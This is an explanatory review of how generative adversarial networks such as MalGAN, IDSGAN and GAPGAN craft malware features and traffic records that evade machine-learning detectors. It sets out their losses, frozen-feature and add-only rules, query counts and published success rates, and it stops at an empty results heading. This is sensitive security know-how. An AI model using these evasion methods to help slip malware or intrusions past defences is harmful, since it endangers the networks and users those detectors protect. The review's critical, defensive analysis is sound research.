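# GAN-generated evasion of malware and intrusion detectors, and why detectors trained on such samples stay open to gradient attacks

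## Learned detectors, adversarial examples and generative adversarial networks

A learned detector is a model trained on labelled examples to classify a program or a network connection as malicious or benign. Such models are used mainly in malware scanners, which judge programs, and in intrusion detection systems (IDS), which flag malicious activity on a network. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) describes two older approaches to intrusion detection. Signature detection matches traffic against patterns from known attacks, so it misses new ones. Anomaly detection flags departures from normal behaviour and raises more false alarms. Machine learning entered the field partly because experts must keep rewriting hand-made rules.

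Learned detectors are vulnerable to evasion, in which an attacker alters a malicious input until the model labels it benign. Since 2017 researchers have trained generative adversarial networks (GANs), pairs of neural networks that learn by competing, to produce such alterations automatically. MalGAN does this for malware and IDSGAN for network traffic. Researchers have then added the GAN's output to the detector's training data to harden it. A recurring question in this literature is whether the hardened detector also resists a different kind of attack.

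### From a connection to a list of numbers

A detector takes as input a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that software computes from the connection or program. For network traffic, the vector usually describes a flow, meaning all the packets sent in either direction between the same two addresses and ports, under the same transport protocol, within a certain time. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen's *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* gives as typical features the flow's duration, the number of packets the initiator sent, the average gap between packets and the length of the longest packet. For a program, the vector is often a list of yes/no entries, each recording whether the program uses a particular operating system function.

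The feature space is the set of all possible feature vectors, and the problem space is the set of real programs or real traffic. Some feature vectors match nothing in the problem space. For example, a flow's bytes per second must equal its bytes divided by its duration, so a vector in which those three numbers disagree describes no possible connection. Before training, researchers usually rescale each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The size of a change to a rescaled feature is therefore measured in standard deviations of that feature.

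The detector turns the vector into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a label. Two ratios then describe how well it does:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

TP counts the malicious samples that the detector flags and FN those it misses; FP counts the benign samples it flags and TN those it passes. Many papers call the detection rate "recall" or "true positive rate". Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate, so the first means little without the second. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, set each detector's threshold so that about 1 percent of benign flows would raise an alarm, and compared detection rates only at that point. Even 1 percent is high, since a network with a million benign flows a day would have ten thousand false alarms.

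Summary scores can hide a low detection rate. In Zaro's tests, a detector built from decision trees (XGBoost) had seen no port scans in training. On port scans it reached an AUROC, a measure averaged over all thresholds, of 0.949 out of 1, but it caught only about 10 percent of them at the 1 percent setting. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, can mislead in a similar way when one class dominates the data. Papers on evasion also report the attack success rate, the share of attacked samples that the detector labels benign. On the same set of samples, this equals 100 percent minus the detection rate.

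### The datasets: NSL-KDD and CICIDS2017

Much of the work on network detectors rests on two public datasets, and both have known faults.

NSL-KDD dates from 2009, but its traffic comes from a 1998 evaluation of intrusion detection systems, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran on simulated traffic. Other researchers turned the recordings into a dataset called KDD'99, with 41 features per connection. Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, found that 78 percent of its training records and 75 percent of its test records were duplicates. They also trained 21 models on samples of it, and all 21 correctly labelled about 98 percent of the training records and 86 percent of the test records. Results on such an easy benchmark hardly distinguish good detectors from mediocre ones. To make NSL-KDD, they removed the duplicates and sampled the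 rest to favour records that some of the models got wrong, which left 125,973 training records and 22,544 test records.

Each record is either normal or belongs to one of four attack categories: denial of service, probing, gaining access to a machine from outside (remote to local), and gaining administrator rights from an ordinary account (user to root). The test portion of the source data includes 14 attack types absent from its training portion.

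Resampling could not repair the traffic itself. Its makers synthesised both the background and the attacks, and nobody checked whether the traffic would produce false alarms as a real network does. Tavallaee and colleagues acknowledged that NSL-KDD might not represent existing networks well, but offered it because little else was public. UNB, the Canadian university that published the dataset, now lists it as unavailable on its page for the dataset.

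*Toward Generating a New Intrusion Detection Dataset and Intrusion Traffic Characterization* (Sharafaldin, Lashkari and Ghorbani, 2018) introduced CICIDS2017 as a modern replacement for older datasets. The dataset covers five days of traffic on a test network, where software agents imitated human users while the researchers launched attacks. It contains over 2.8 million flows in 15 classes, and each flow has about 80 features.

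Engelen and colleagues went back to the raw recordings and found that 25.9 percent of the flows were artefacts. The tool that built the flows treated a TCP connection as closed once one side signalled that it was finished, although TCP requires both sides to do so. The few leftover packets became a separate flow with the same label as the original connection. The labelling also counted any flow between an attacker's machine and a victim's machine within the attack's time window as an attack, even if the attacker sent no data in it. After Engelen and colleagues repaired the tool and relabelled the empty flows, web brute-force attacks fell from 1,507 flows to 151 and botnet traffic from 1,956 to 738.

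Those errors changed what detectors learned. On the original data, a random forest (a detector that takes a vote among many decision trees) learned to identify botnet traffic by its reset packets, which are a sign of a failed connection. It caught 45 percent of botnet flows on the original data and 99 percent on the corrected data. Its overall accuracy was 99 percent on both, which is how such errors could go unnoticed for years.

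CICIDS2017 now has several corrected versions. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, reported many more errors in CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor, and published a rebuilt dataset with the labelling rules. LYCOS-IDS2017, introduced in *Network Intrusion Detection*, starts from the same raw recordings but uses a new tool to extract the features. The traffic in both is still simulated. Even the patched version of the original extraction tool cuts long connections into flows differently from standard network equipment, according to *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024). Zaro still had to remove 384,746 exact duplicates from Liu and colleagues' release, about 18 percent of the usable flows.

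Results on the original CICIDS2017 should therefore be discounted somewhat, especially the near-perfect detection rates. A comparison of one detector on the same flows before and after an attack is probably less affected.

### Evasion and what the attacker knows

Evasion happens after training, when the detector is in use, whereas poisoning tampers with the training data. How hard evasion is depends on what the attacker can see. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the detector's parameters and can calculate exactly how each feature affects the score. In the black-box setting, the attacker sees only the detector's outputs, which may be labels or scores.

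A black-box attacker has two main options. The attacker can query the detector repeatedly, keeping each change that lowers the malicious score, or train a substitute model to imitate it, attack the substitute with full knowledge of how it works, and send the resulting samples to the real target. The substitute method often works because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that models with different architectures, trained on different parts of the data, frequently misclassify the same altered inputs.

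### Adversarial examples and gradient attacks

An adversarial example is an input that a model labels wrongly because someone has made a small change to it, chosen to do the most damage. Random changes of the same size usually have little effect. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If the model has *n* features and its weights have average size *m*, an attacker who moves every feature by ε in the direction its weight favours shifts the score by ε·*m*·*n*. With 80 features, an average weight size of 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the score shifts by 4. The shift grows with the number of features, even though no feature moves by more than ε. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

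For a neural network, the gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model's output is for an input *x* with true label *y*, given the model's parameters θ. Its gradient with respect to *x* tells the attacker, for each feature, which direction makes the output more wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step in that direction:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

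The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each feature, so every feature with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε. For a malicious sample, a higher loss means a score closer to benign. Using ε = 0.25 on images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues raised one neural network's error rate to 89.4 percent.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat it as the standard strong attack:

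$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, usually all those that move no feature by more than ε. Π stands for projection, which moves any step that lands outside *S* back to the nearest point inside it. FGSM assumes that the loss rises in a straight line from the starting point, while PGD can follow a curve. When Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, it ended at very similar loss values each time. They therefore conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

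The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that a test allows, and its meaning depends on the units of the features. In photographs, a small ε means a change that nobody can see, but network flows have no comparable standard. Zaro worked in a rescaled logarithmic space and converted the budgets back to changes in the original features. The median feature could change by a factor of about 1.18 at ε = 0.05, about 1.9 at ε = 0.2 and about 5 at ε = 0.5. Other authors rescale without the logarithm, so the same ε allows a different change in their papers. Budgets from two papers are comparable only if the preprocessing matches.

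In Zaro's results for a small convolutional neural network, at the very large budget of 0.5, random changes left the detection rate at 96.7 percent. PGD samples transferred from a substitute lowered it to 75.8 percent, and white-box PGD to 22.0 percent. A black-box search that only queried the detector's score lowered it to 18.7 percent, though on a smaller sample of flows, so hiding the parameters gives little protection if the attacker can read the score.

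FGSM and PGD cannot run directly on a detector built from decision trees, because the gradient does not show the attacker which way to change the input. A tree checks one feature at a time against a fixed threshold, for example whether the duration is above a certain value, and ends in a leaf with a fixed output. A slight change to the input nearly always leads to the same leaf, so the gradient is zero. Exactly at a threshold, the output jumps and the gradient does not exist.

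That hinders one method of attack but is little evidence that the trees are robust. Search and transfer attacks still apply, and recent results with them disagree sharply. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) made FGSM samples against a neural network and tested them on a random forest, whose accuracy fell by 73 percentage points from 99.98 percent at a budget of only 0.01. Zaro found almost no damage to random forests at a nominal budget twenty times larger, and confirmed it with an exact solver, which proved for at least 99.8 percent of the tested flows that no permitted change would evade the forest.

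The datasets and measures differ, but the difference in permitted changes may matter most. Zaro let the attacker alter only the 42 of 82 features that the attacker's own machine could plausibly influence. Raj and colleagues' feature list includes the flow's identifier and timestamp. Engelen and colleagues advise leaving these out because a model can learn the labels from them without learning anything about attacks. A forest that splits on such features may fail when they change slightly.

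### The GAN game

Ian Goodfellow is also the first author of the work that introduced GANs. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, train two neural networks against each other. The generator *G* takes random noise *z* and turns it into a sample *G(z)*. The discriminator *D* takes a sample and estimates the probability that it came from the real data. They play for a single value:

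$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real } x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{noise } z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average, over real samples in the first term and over noise inputs in the second. The discriminator raises this value by giving real samples high probabilities and generated samples low ones. The generator lowers it by producing samples to which the discriminator gives high probabilities. Training alternates between the two networks. Goodfellow and colleagues liken the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In theory, the game ends when the generated samples follow the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator can then do no better than output ½ for every sample.

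GANs are harder to train in practice than in theory. Early in training, the discriminator rejects the generator's poor output with near certainty, so the term log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))) becomes nearly flat and the generator gets almost no gradient. The usual remedy is to train the generator to maximise log *D*(*G*(*z*)) instead, which has the same end point but gives a stronger gradient at the start. A generator can also collapse, mapping many different noise inputs to the same few outputs.

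In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) replaced the discriminator with a "critic" that gives each sample a score. Training uses these scores to estimate the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability mass would have to move, and how far, to turn the generated distribution into the real one. This distance changes smoothly as the generator improves, so the generator still gets a useful gradient when its samples are easy to tell from real ones, and training is more stable.

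Researchers adapt GAN training to evade detectors. The generator takes a malicious sample and noise as input, and learns to produce samples that a network imitating the detector labels benign.

### Two meanings of "adversarial training"

Papers on GANs, such as *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models* (2019), sometimes use "adversarial training" to mean the game between generator and discriminator. In work on detectors, the term refers to a defence and covers two procedures that have little else in common.

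Generated-sample training adds a GAN's output, labelled malicious, to the detector's training data and then trains the detector in the ordinary way. The generator learned to fool an earlier detector, or an imitation of it, and the new detector learns to recognise what that generator tends to produce. The procedure does not search for inputs that would fool the new detector.

At every step of worst-case adversarial training, an attack such as PGD searches for the most damaging change to each training sample within a budget ε against the current detector, and the detector then trains on the result. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem, with the attack as the inner maximum. The search is only approximate, but the explicit aim is low loss on every input within ε of a training sample. Attacking the finished detector with the same budget tests whether it meets that aim. Training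 on generated samples sets no budget and doesn't explicitly aim for low loss on every input near a training sample.

In an early experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained an image classifier on FGSM examples that they continually updated to target the current version of the model. Its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. When they trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size instead, the error rates were still 86.2 and 90.4 percent for two kinds of noise. Random changes mostly cancel out across the features, so the model rarely trains on the combination that causes errors. This control shows that adding just any samples close to the training data is not enough, but it does not settle how well a GAN's samples work, since they are far from random noise.

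The two procedures are easy to confuse with each other and with a third use of GANs. Many researchers generate extra samples of a rare attack only to balance the training data. Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues (2025) distinguish such balancing from hardening in *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity*, a review of 289 publications on GANs in cyber defence. They argue that a claim of hardening needs a stated attacker, a budget and a result on unaltered data, and preferably a test against an attack that adapts to the defence or that the detector has not encountered. Of the 200 publications on detection in their review, 179 named no specific threat.

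## MalGAN and generated malware features

*Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) introduced MalGAN, which later work on GANs for malware mostly modifies or uses as a comparison. MalGAN is designed for the black-box setting, because malware authors seldom have the parameters of a model that runs inside antivirus software or on a vendor's servers. Hu and Tan assume that the attacker knows which features the detector uses, can submit samples freely, and learns whether each one is flagged, but does not know whether the detector is a neural network, a random forest or something else.

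### The feature vector and the add-only rule

MalGAN represents a program by 160 yes/no entries, one for each of 160 operating system functions (system APIs), such as the one for writing to a file. An entry can only flip or stay the same, so the entries can't all be changed slightly, as the pixels of an image can. The natural measure of a change is the number of flipped entries.

The generator may only turn zeros into ones, so it can add features but not remove them. Hu and Tan reason that removing a call could break the malware, since a program that no longer calls the file-writing function cannot write files. They treat added features as irrelevant to what the program does. The rule is meant to keep the altered program working, though it may not always do so.

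Adding features can help an attacker only if the detector treats some features as signs of a benign program. Logistic regression, one of the detectors in the paper, is the simplest case. It computes a weighted sum of a program's features and converts it to a probability of malware. Features more common in benign programs tend to get negative weights. If a program lacks enough of these features that their negative weights would outweigh its suspicious features, adding them will bring its score below the detection threshold.

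### From generator output to altered vector

The generator is a neural network that takes a malware vector *m* and a short list of random numbers *z*. It outputs a vector *o* containing a number between 0 and 1 for each of the 160 features. The altered vector keeps all the program's original features and adds those whose output is above 0.5. Because *z* is random, the generator can produce several different altered vectors from one program.

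Rounding at 0.5 causes a problem in training. A slight change in the generator's output usually leaves the rounded result as it was, so the gradient is zero and the generator learns nothing. During training, Hu and Tan therefore use a smooth version:

$$G(m, z) = \max(m, o)$$

Suppose there are only four features, the program has the first and fourth, and the generator outputs 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7. The smooth version takes the larger of the program's value and the generator's output for each feature, which gives (1, 0.9, 0.3, 1). The rounded version is (1, 1, 0, 1), so the attack adds only the second feature. If the program already has a feature, the maximum is 1 whatever the generator outputs, so no gradient reaches the generator through that feature. For the other features, the maximum is the generator's output, and the gradient shows whether raising or lowering it would make the vector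 look less malicious.

### What the two losses reward

The gradient has to come from somewhere, and the real detector gives only labels. MalGAN therefore trains a substitute detector, a second neural network that outputs *D(x)*, its estimate of the probability that a vector *x* is malware. Its training data are altered malware from the generator and benign programs that the attacker has collected. The black-box detector labels all of them first, and the true labels play no part. The substitute's loss is:

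$$L_D = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in BB_{\text{benign}}}\big[\log(1 - D(x))\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in BB_{\text{malware}}}\big[\log D(x)\big]$$

BB stands for "black box". The first set contains the samples that the black-box detector passed, and the second contains those it flagged. The loss is low when the substitute gives the first set a low probability of malware and the second a high one. The substitute therefore learns to match the detector even when the detector is wrong. For example, if the detector passes an altered malware sample, the substitute learns to label it benign.

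The generator's loss is:

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}_{m \in \text{malware},\; z}\big[\log D(G(m, z))\big]$$

The generator's loss averages over all the attacker's malware, regardless of how the detector classified it. The loss falls as the substitute assigns the altered vectors a lower probability of being malware, so training favors added features that lead the substitute to classify a program as benign.

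Because the substitute takes the place of an ordinary GAN's discriminator, neither loss rewards resemblance to real programs. Neither loss penalizes the number of added features either, so a vector that switches on a hundred extra functions scores as well as one that switches on three if both fool the substitute equally.

Training alternates between the substitute and the generator. The generator alters a batch of malware, and the black-box detector labels it along with a batch of benign programs. The substitute updates on those labels, and the generator then updates against the substitute. The substitute therefore keeps learning how the real detector classifies the kind of vector that the generator currently produces.

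This takes many verdicts from the detector. Hu and Tan give no count, but their figures imply roughly 1.3 million queries on malware alone. When attacker and detector shared training data, the generator trained on about 32,000 malware programs, and a random forest's detection rate fell close to zero after about 40 passes through them. Each pass produces new altered vectors, and each vector needs a label. An attacker with a private copy of the detector could easily make that many queries, but a remote scanning service would have many chances to notice them.

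### Results on six kinds of detector

Hu and Tan used 180,000 programs from a program-sharing website, about 30 percent of them malware. They trained six detectors: a random forest, logistic regression, a single decision tree, a support vector machine (which separates the classes with a boundary as far as possible from both), a small neural network, and a vote among those five. In one experiment, MalGAN and the detector trained on the same 80 percent of the programs. In the other, each trained on a different 40 percent. Both experiments used the remaining 20 percent for testing. They expect a real attacker's data to overlap partly with the detector's, since attackers and antivirus companies collect some of their programs from the same public sources.

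The table gives detection rates on the test programs, in percent, before and after the attack.

| Detector | Shared data: before | Shared data: after | Separate data: before | Separate data: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.38 | 0.19 | 94.95 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression | 92.27 | 0.00 | 91.81 | 0.01 |
| Decision tree | 93.98 | 0.16 | 91.97 | 2.11 |
| Support vector machine | 93.13 | 0.00 | 92.78 | 0.00 |
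| Neural network | 94.89 | 0.00 | 94.40 | 0.00 |
| Vote of the five | 95.64 | 0.00 | 94.45 | 0.00 |

Results on the training programs were almost the same, with at most 0.20 percent detected when MalGAN and the detector shared training data and 2.18 percent when they used separate data. Nearly all the remaining detections came from the two tree-based detectors. Hu and Tan attribute this to the detectors' structure, since a neural network can imitate another neural network or a linear model very closely but a tree less closely. Still, a substitute that had never seen the tree's training data imitated it well enough for 98 percent of the malware to evade detection.

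The paper reports no false positive rates, so it is unclear how strict the detectors were. This weakens the "before" columns more than the comparison, because the same detector produced both the before and after results. It matters more that Hu and Tan do not say how many features the generator added and did not test adding the same number at random. Without that control, some of the drop in detection could occur because the detectors do poorly on any vector with unusually many features.

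### The comparison with a gradient attack

MalGAN's main claim to superiority is based on a comparison with Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*. They attacked neural networks that detect malicious Android apps, using full access to the networks' parameters. Their method calculates how the network's output responds to each feature, adds the one absent feature that most raises the benign score, and repeats until the label flips or the number of changes reaches a limit. Like MalGAN, it never removes features. It adds them only to the app's manifest, the file that declares such things as the app's permissions. On DREBIN, a collection of more than 120,000 apps, the attack got up to 85 percent of the malicious ones past a detector.

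Hu and Tan applied this method to a random forest whose internals the attacker could not see. They trained a substitute neural network to imitate the forest, computed the gradients on the substitute, and tested the resulting vectors on the forest. The forest still caught 93.52 percent of the altered training samples and 90.96 percent of the altered test samples. When they retrained the substitute on the altered samples at every step, detection fell to 46.18 percent on the training samples but only to 90.12 percent on the test samples.

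They concluded that the gradient-based approach has too little capacity to produce good adversarial examples, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The first substitute had learned only from unaltered programs, so it had no information on how the forest treats malware with added features, which is what the attack produces. The 91 percent mostly measures how badly the substitute's gradients predict the forest's behaviour on such malware. The best evidence for this reading is that retraining the substitute, with the attack method unchanged, halved the forest's detection rate on the programs the substitute had learned from.

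MalGAN is itself a gradient method, since its generator learns by following the substitute's gradients. Its advantages are that the substitute is updated along with the generator and that the generator can apply what it has learned to new malware. The second advantage was large on unseen programs, with 0.19 percent detected against 90.12 percent. But Hu and Tan never ran a gradient attack with full access to a neural network on their own data, which would show how strong gradient attacks are. Their result is no reason to think that a detector that withstands MalGAN's samples would also withstand a gradient attack on its own parameters.

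*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (Podschwadt and Takabi, 2019) compares MalGAN with the attack of Grosse and colleagues on the same neural networks. It uses two sets of Android features, one with 500 selected features from DREBIN and the other with 330 permissions from a small collection of 398 apps. Unaltered malware evaded the networks 5.6 percent of the time on DREBIN and 11.7 percent on the permissions data. The attack of Grosse and colleagues, which had full access to the networks, raised these rates to 32.8 and 100 percent. MalGAN raised the rate on the permissions data to 77.1 percent, but on DREBIN its rate was 0 percent, which means its output was easier to detect than the original malware.

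The two attacks differ even more in how many features they change. On DREBIN, the gradient attack changed about 2 features per sample on average, while MalGAN changed about 227 of the 500. On the permissions data, the averages were about 14 and 164. Podschwadt and Takabi point out that MalGAN has no way to control how much it changes. They also tried adding randomly chosen features a few at a time, and the evasion rate stayed close to its natural level on both datasets.

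However, they seem to have trained MalGAN's generator against one neural network and measured evasion on another, which would put MalGAN at the same disadvantage as the gradient method in Hu and Tan's comparison. The permissions dataset is also tiny. With a quarter of it held out for testing, the 77 percent is based on about 50 malicious apps.

### What the attacker must already have

MalGAN depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker knows the detector's features. Hu and Tan argue that an attacker could find out the type of feature by submitting test programs and watching which changes alter the verdict. Labaca Castro, Schmitt and Dreo Rodosek, in *Training GANs to Generate Adversarial Examples Against Malware Classification*, call the assumption strong and largely unrealistic, because it requires the attacker to identify the whole feature space. They add that API features alone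 are a limited way to represent a program. The detector they attack uses 2,350 features, which also cover the file's headers, sections and text strings.

Hu and Tan also work only with feature vectors. They don't report rebuilding any program to match an altered vector, or running one to check that it still does what the malware did. Their figures measure how easily a generator can find yes/no vectors that a detector classifies as benign. That isn't enough to support their claim that machine learning "can hardly work" for malware detection, which they base partly on how quickly MalGAN recovered each time they retrained the detector.

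### Repeating MalGAN on other data

MalGAN's near-zero detection rates have not always been reproduced. In *Mal-D2GAN*, Hoang, Pham and Bui (2025) ran MalGAN as a baseline on 20,000 samples with 160 API features. On test programs, logistic regression detected 0.43 percent of the altered malware, close to the original result. The random forest still detected 31.80 percent and the neural network 37.15 percent, where Hu and Tan had reported 0.19 and 0. Two detectors outside the original six caught more. Gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, caught 51.33 percent, and a nearest-neighbour model, which labels a sample by the most similar training samples, caught 61.31 percent.

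Training time may explain part of the gap. Hoang and colleagues trained for 20 passes through the data, while in the original experiment the random forest's detection rate reached zero only near the fortieth. Their dataset was also a ninth of the size and 70 percent malware, whereas the original was mostly benign. Papers that propose a rival method rarely test the baseline with the most care, so the new figures do not refute the old ones. They do show that MalGAN's success depends on the data and the training, and that the original results are a poor guide to how it would perform elsewhere.

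### Later GANs for malware

Some successors kept Hu and Tan's threat model but changed the training. According to *Generative Adversarial Networks for Malware Detection* (Dunmore et al., 2023), two groups replaced the logarithms in MalGAN's losses with squared errors, mainly to stop the generator from collapsing onto a few outputs. Hoang and colleagues tested one such system, Mal-LSGAN, and found that detectors caught between 1 and 21 percent of the altered malware, depending on the detector.

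Mal-D2GAN, the paper's own system, also uses squared errors and adds a second detector beside the substitute, trained on true labels to separate benign programs from the generator's output. This in effect restores the ordinary GAN discriminator that MalGAN dropped, so the generator is rewarded for vectors that look like benign programs as well as for vectors that the real detector passes. Detection on test programs fell to 2.38 percent for the random forest and to 0.18 percent or less for the seven other detectors. The detectors were not identical across the three systems (the random forest's detection rate before the attack ranged from 94.74 to 98.16 percent), but this variation is much too small to explain the differences after the attack. The attacker still needs to know the real detector's features and to query it without limit.

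*A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (Louthánová, Kozák and colleagues, 2023) describes Improved MalGAN, which Kawai and colleagues published in 2019. The original MalGAN needs a large malware collection, but the improved version trains on a single malware sample. It also gives the generator and the detector different lists of API features, whereas the original uses the same list for both. Both changes make the setup closer to that of an attacker who has one program and can only guess which features the detector uses.

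GAPGAN, introduced by Yuan, Zhou and colleagues in *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Based Malware Binaries Detection with GAN*, does not need to guess features because it targets detectors that read a file's raw bytes. The generator produces extra content for the file, and a discriminator imitates the black-box detector as in MalGAN. The headline result is a 100 percent success rate against MalConv, a well-known neural network of this type, with added content equal to 2.5 percent of the detector's input. That result is for the dataset with the shortest files. On the other three datasets, the same proportion gave success rates of 18 to 36 percent.

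Yuan and colleagues tested random bytes as a control, which the MalGAN paper did not do. With added content equal to 10 percent of the input, random bytes got 60 percent of the malware past MalConv on one dataset and 58 percent on another, while their black-box GAN, GAPGAN, reached 98 and 77 percent. Much of the apparent success of such attacks on MalConv therefore comes from its weakness to any added content. They also ran a gradient attack with full access to each of five detectors on the two datasets. It did better than GAPGAN in six of the ten cases and worse in four, so the two were roughly level. GAPGAN was much faster per sample because a GAN does most of its computation during training. Once trained, it produced a sample in about 0.02 seconds, while the gradient attack took more than two hours.

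Two other systems target whole files and real products, but offer fewer numerical results. Labaca Castro and colleagues designed a GAN that outputs valid Windows programs, but their short paper mentions only preliminary results and gives no evasion rate for the GAN. MalFox (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) uses a generator with convolutional layers to attack detectors run by third parties. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) classes MalFox as a black-box attack on antivirus products that preserves the program's function.

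### GANs among generation methods in 2025 and 2026

GANs are now one of several families of methods, and researchers who test detectors often leave them out. Louthánová and colleagues listed fifteen published attacks on detectors for Windows programs. Three used GANs, five used gradients, four used reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error which changes lower the detector's score) and three used evolutionary search. They tested five attacks themselves, none of which used a GAN. The best, a reinforcement learning system, evaded nine antivirus products 44 percent of the time on average, far less often than near-zero detection rates against a laboratory-trained model would suggest. None of the others averaged more than 11 percent.

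*Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, genetic and gradient methods, but no GAN. Its stated selection criterion is that a generator should need no prior training, which rules out MalGAN and its descendants. Rullo's *Phantomware* (2026) reviews GANs alongside gradient methods, reinforcement learning, genetic algorithms, large language models and diffusion models (which generate data by removing noise step by step). The eleven attacks in its experiments are all gradient-based or genetic.

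*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) ran five generators, including one that combines a GAN with reinforcement learning, on tens of thousands of malware files. The GAN-based generator supplied 47.5 percent of the samples in the larger of the paper's two sets. That share overstates its success, because its own detector flagged far more of the original files, so it attempted more of them. Its results were inconsistent against EMBER, the decision-tree model used as the main test. In the larger set, EMBER detected 3,001 altered files whose originals it had missed, and all but one came from this generator.

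The researchers also found two faults in it, but only in the final check. Across the two sets, it returned the same output for different inputs 2,475 times and returned the input unchanged 502 times. The first fault resembles the mode collapse that GANs are prone to, although the reinforcement learning half could equally be the cause. Against commercial antivirus products, it did comparatively well on the larger set, and better than the generators trained against EMBER. Jureček is also an author of the 2023 comparison, so these studies give a somewhat narrow view of what the field uses.

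GANs are still commonly used to generate extra training data. Rullo cites seven papers that use them to generate malware as feature vectors or images that do not correspond to working programs. *Generating Synthetic Malware Samples Using Generative AI* (2026) describes a Wasserstein GAN as the state of the art in earlier work on generating malware data, and compares it with a plain GAN and a diffusion model. Little of this work has reached practice. Of the publications that Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues reviewed, 45 percent were offline proofs of concept, and none showed a system validated in sustained operation.

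## IDSGAN and generated traffic records

*IDSGAN* (Lin, Shi and Xue, 2018) applies MalGAN's approach to network traffic. Its attacker, much like Hu and Tan's, has access to the detector's features and labels but not to the model.

An NSL-KDD record has 41 features, 32 of them continuous, so a generator can raise or lower those 32 by any amount, whereas MalGAN could only change a zero to a one. This gives the attack more possible changes, but it also removes the simple rule MalGAN used to keep a program working, because "only add features" has no clear equivalent for a connection's error rate.

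### Frozen features

IDSGAN freezes part of each record instead of using the add-only rule. NSL-KDD's features fall into four groups. Nine intrinsic features describe the connection, such as its duration and protocol. Thirteen content features describe activity within it, such as failed logins. Nine time-based features summarise connections to the same host or service in the previous two seconds, and ten host-based features do the same for the previous 100 connections.

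Lin and colleagues marked certain feature groups as essential to each category of attack, following Lee and Stolfo's 2000 work on intrusion features. Denial-of-service attacks depend on the intrinsic and time-based groups, so the generator may alter only the other 23 features. User-to-root and remote-to-local attacks depend on the intrinsic and content groups, which leaves 19 features to alter. For probing attacks, the generator may alter only the 13 content features.

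The generator takes random numbers and an attack record whose features are all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It outputs a new record in which the frozen features keep their old values. Output values below 0 become 0, those above 1 become 1, and yes/no features round to 0 or 1. The three features with more than two categories (protocol, service and connection status) are all intrinsic, so the generator never has to choose among categories. Changeable features can move any distance within the 0-to-1 range. Each training run covers one attack category, so each one needs its own generator.

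### The two losses

IDSGAN is a Wasserstein GAN, and its discriminator doubles as a substitute detector. As in MalGAN, the black-box detector's labels sort the normal and altered records into two sets, *B*<sub>normal</sub> for the records it passed and *B*<sub>attack</sub> for those it flagged. The discriminator's loss is:

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_{s \in B_{\text{normal}}}\big[D(s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \in B_{\text{attack}}}\big[D(s)\big]$$

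The loss is low when passed records get low scores and flagged records get high ones. A high score therefore means that the detector would probably flag the record. The generator tries to lower the average score of its altered attacks, where *M* is an original attack record and *N* the random input:

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}_{M \in S_{\text{attack}},\; N}\big[D(G(M, N))\big]$$

These are MalGAN's losses without the logarithms. The change matters most when the generator is doing badly, because MalGAN's loss then becomes nearly flat, as an ordinary GAN's can early in training. IDSGAN's discriminator outputs an unbounded score that doesn't flatten this way, and a cap on the size of its weights keeps the score from changing too steeply.

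IDSGAN resembles an ordinary Wasserstein GAN less closely. Its discriminator compares traffic the detector passed with traffic it flagged, rather than real samples with generated ones, so an altered attack that gets past the detector is grouped with the normal traffic that was let through. As in MalGAN, neither the generator's loss nor the discriminator's rewards small changes or similarity to real traffic.

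### Results for seven detectors

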